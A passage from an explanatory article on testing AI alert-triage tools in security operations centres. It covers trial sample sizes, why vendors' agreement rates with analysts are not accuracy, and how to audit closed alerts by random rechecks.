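Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates without and with the statement, and *m* is their average. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 46% to 30%, *m* is 0.38 and *n* is about 143.

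Smaller effects need far more decisions:

| Miss rate with the statement | Decisions per group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 30% | 143 |
| 36% | 378 |
| 40% | 1,066 |

These must be independent decisions on attacks that the detector called benign. Each analyst sees one such attack, so the trial needs 143 analysts per group, or 286 in all. Bono excluded 13 of 180 participants for very low scores. At a similar rate, the SOC would have to recruit about 310 analysts. With 56 per group, the size of the informed group in the Microsoft trial, the trial would have about a 41% chance of detecting the fall.

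The trial would need fewer analysts if each saw several wrongly labelled attacks, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of decisions by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of such attacks per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's decisions. With four attacks each and a correlation of 0.2, the trial needs 229 decisions per group, or 58 analysts. But to keep the error rate among benign labels at one in 20, each analyst would have to judge 80 alerts marked benign.

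Few SOCs employ that many analysts, so several would have to run the trial together. One session also cannot show whether analysts stop reading the statement after a few weeks, which would require a longer trial during live work. In that trial, authorised testers would carry out harmless simulated attacks so that the researchers know which alerts should be escalated.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

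Vendors often offer a much easier test, the rate at which the AI and human analysts reach the same verdict. The security company Stellar Cyber announced 99.7% agreement on 138,475 alerts over 124 days of customer trials, and presented this as an answer to whether AI can be trusted to make decisions. According to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, the figures come from customers' end-of-trial reports.

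Agreement of 99.7% leaves about 415 disagreements. Even if the analysts were always right, all of them could be attacks that the AI missed. If attacks made up only 0.3% of the alerts, an AI that missed them all could still reach 99.7% agreement.

Analysts can also be wrong. If an AI and an analyst both close an alert about a real attack as harmless, their shared mistake counts as a success when agreement is the measure. If the only verdicts are "attack" and "harmless", 99.7% agreement means the AI's overall accuracy is within 0.3 percentage points of the analysts'. For example, if the analysts were right 90% of the time, the AI was right between 89.7% and 90.3% of the time.

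Agreement also rises when analysts see the AI's verdict before deciding. In the Microsoft trial, the published rates imply that analysts who saw the agent's verdicts agreed with 83% of them, while analysts who never saw them reached the same verdict 65% of the time. The agent's accuracy was 92% for both groups. Stellar Cyber's announcement doesn't state whether its customers' analysts decided before seeing the AI's verdict.

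The same problem affects other vendors' figures. CrowdStrike says its tool's agreement with its own expert team, which is over 98%, demonstrates accuracy. But it trained the tool on millions of triage decisions and developed it closely with that team, so the tool may also have learned the team's mistakes. Elastic reports that its agents' "correctness" rose from 60% to 92%, but it measures this by comparing the AI's verdict with the reason the analyst gave for closing the case. Its agents read the analysts' past reasons as "the truth" before giving a verdict. This probably gives them useful local knowledge, but it also teaches them to predict what analysts will accept.

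Software can blur the distinction further. Elastic has added a "Close Case: AI Correct" button, which fills in the closing notes and closes the case. Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026) reports that Elastic's newer AlertZero product records actions that analysts approve as the analysts' own decisions. If a SOC later compared the AI with those records, it would partly be comparing the AI with itself. The audit record should therefore distinguish a decision the analyst made before seeing the AI's verdict from a one-click approval.

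Elastic advises customers to compare the AI's results with how their analysts would handle the same alerts before letting it close any automatically. The comparison is much more informative if the analysts decide before seeing the AI's answer and someone fully investigates both the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

### Rechecking closed alerts

After release, a SOC can't rely on planted errors alone, because the network and the attacks will change. It should regularly investigate a random sample of closed alerts in full. The sample has to include alerts that software closed without a person, because a check limited to analysts' decisions would miss them. Elastic lets AI close 12% of its own SOC's cases this way.

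The reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the original card, and needs new evidence. *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (The Hacker News, 2026), an article by the security vendor Intezer, describes 82,000 alerts for which the company scanned the computer's memory. About 2,600 machines had an active infection, and endpoint software had already reported 51% of those infections as dealt with. In those cases, a reviewer who reread only the original alert would probably have closed it again. Intezer sells such investigations, and the scanned alerts may not be typical, so the figures don't give a general rate of missed attacks.

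Suppose the SOC rechecks 300 closed alerts each quarter, or about five per working day. If it finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 1% of all closed alerts. Among 10,000 closed alerts, that could still mean up to 100 missed attacks.

The SOC can also use the sample to test the probabilities on the cards. If the 300 cards showed an average 1% chance of an attack, the SOC should expect about three attacks, or fewer if analysts closed some alerts after finding new evidence. Ten attacks would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand samples, provided the attacks were separate events. If the SOC finds that many, it should check for drift, missing records or a faulty calibrator, and stop automatically closing similar alerts until it finds the cause.

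The SOC should also compare alerts with and without a limitation statement. If missed attacks cluster where endpoint records were absent, and analysts rarely requested those records, the statement is accurate but has not changed what analysts do. The SOC could then have the software request the records automatically, or block closure of the alert until someone has checked them.
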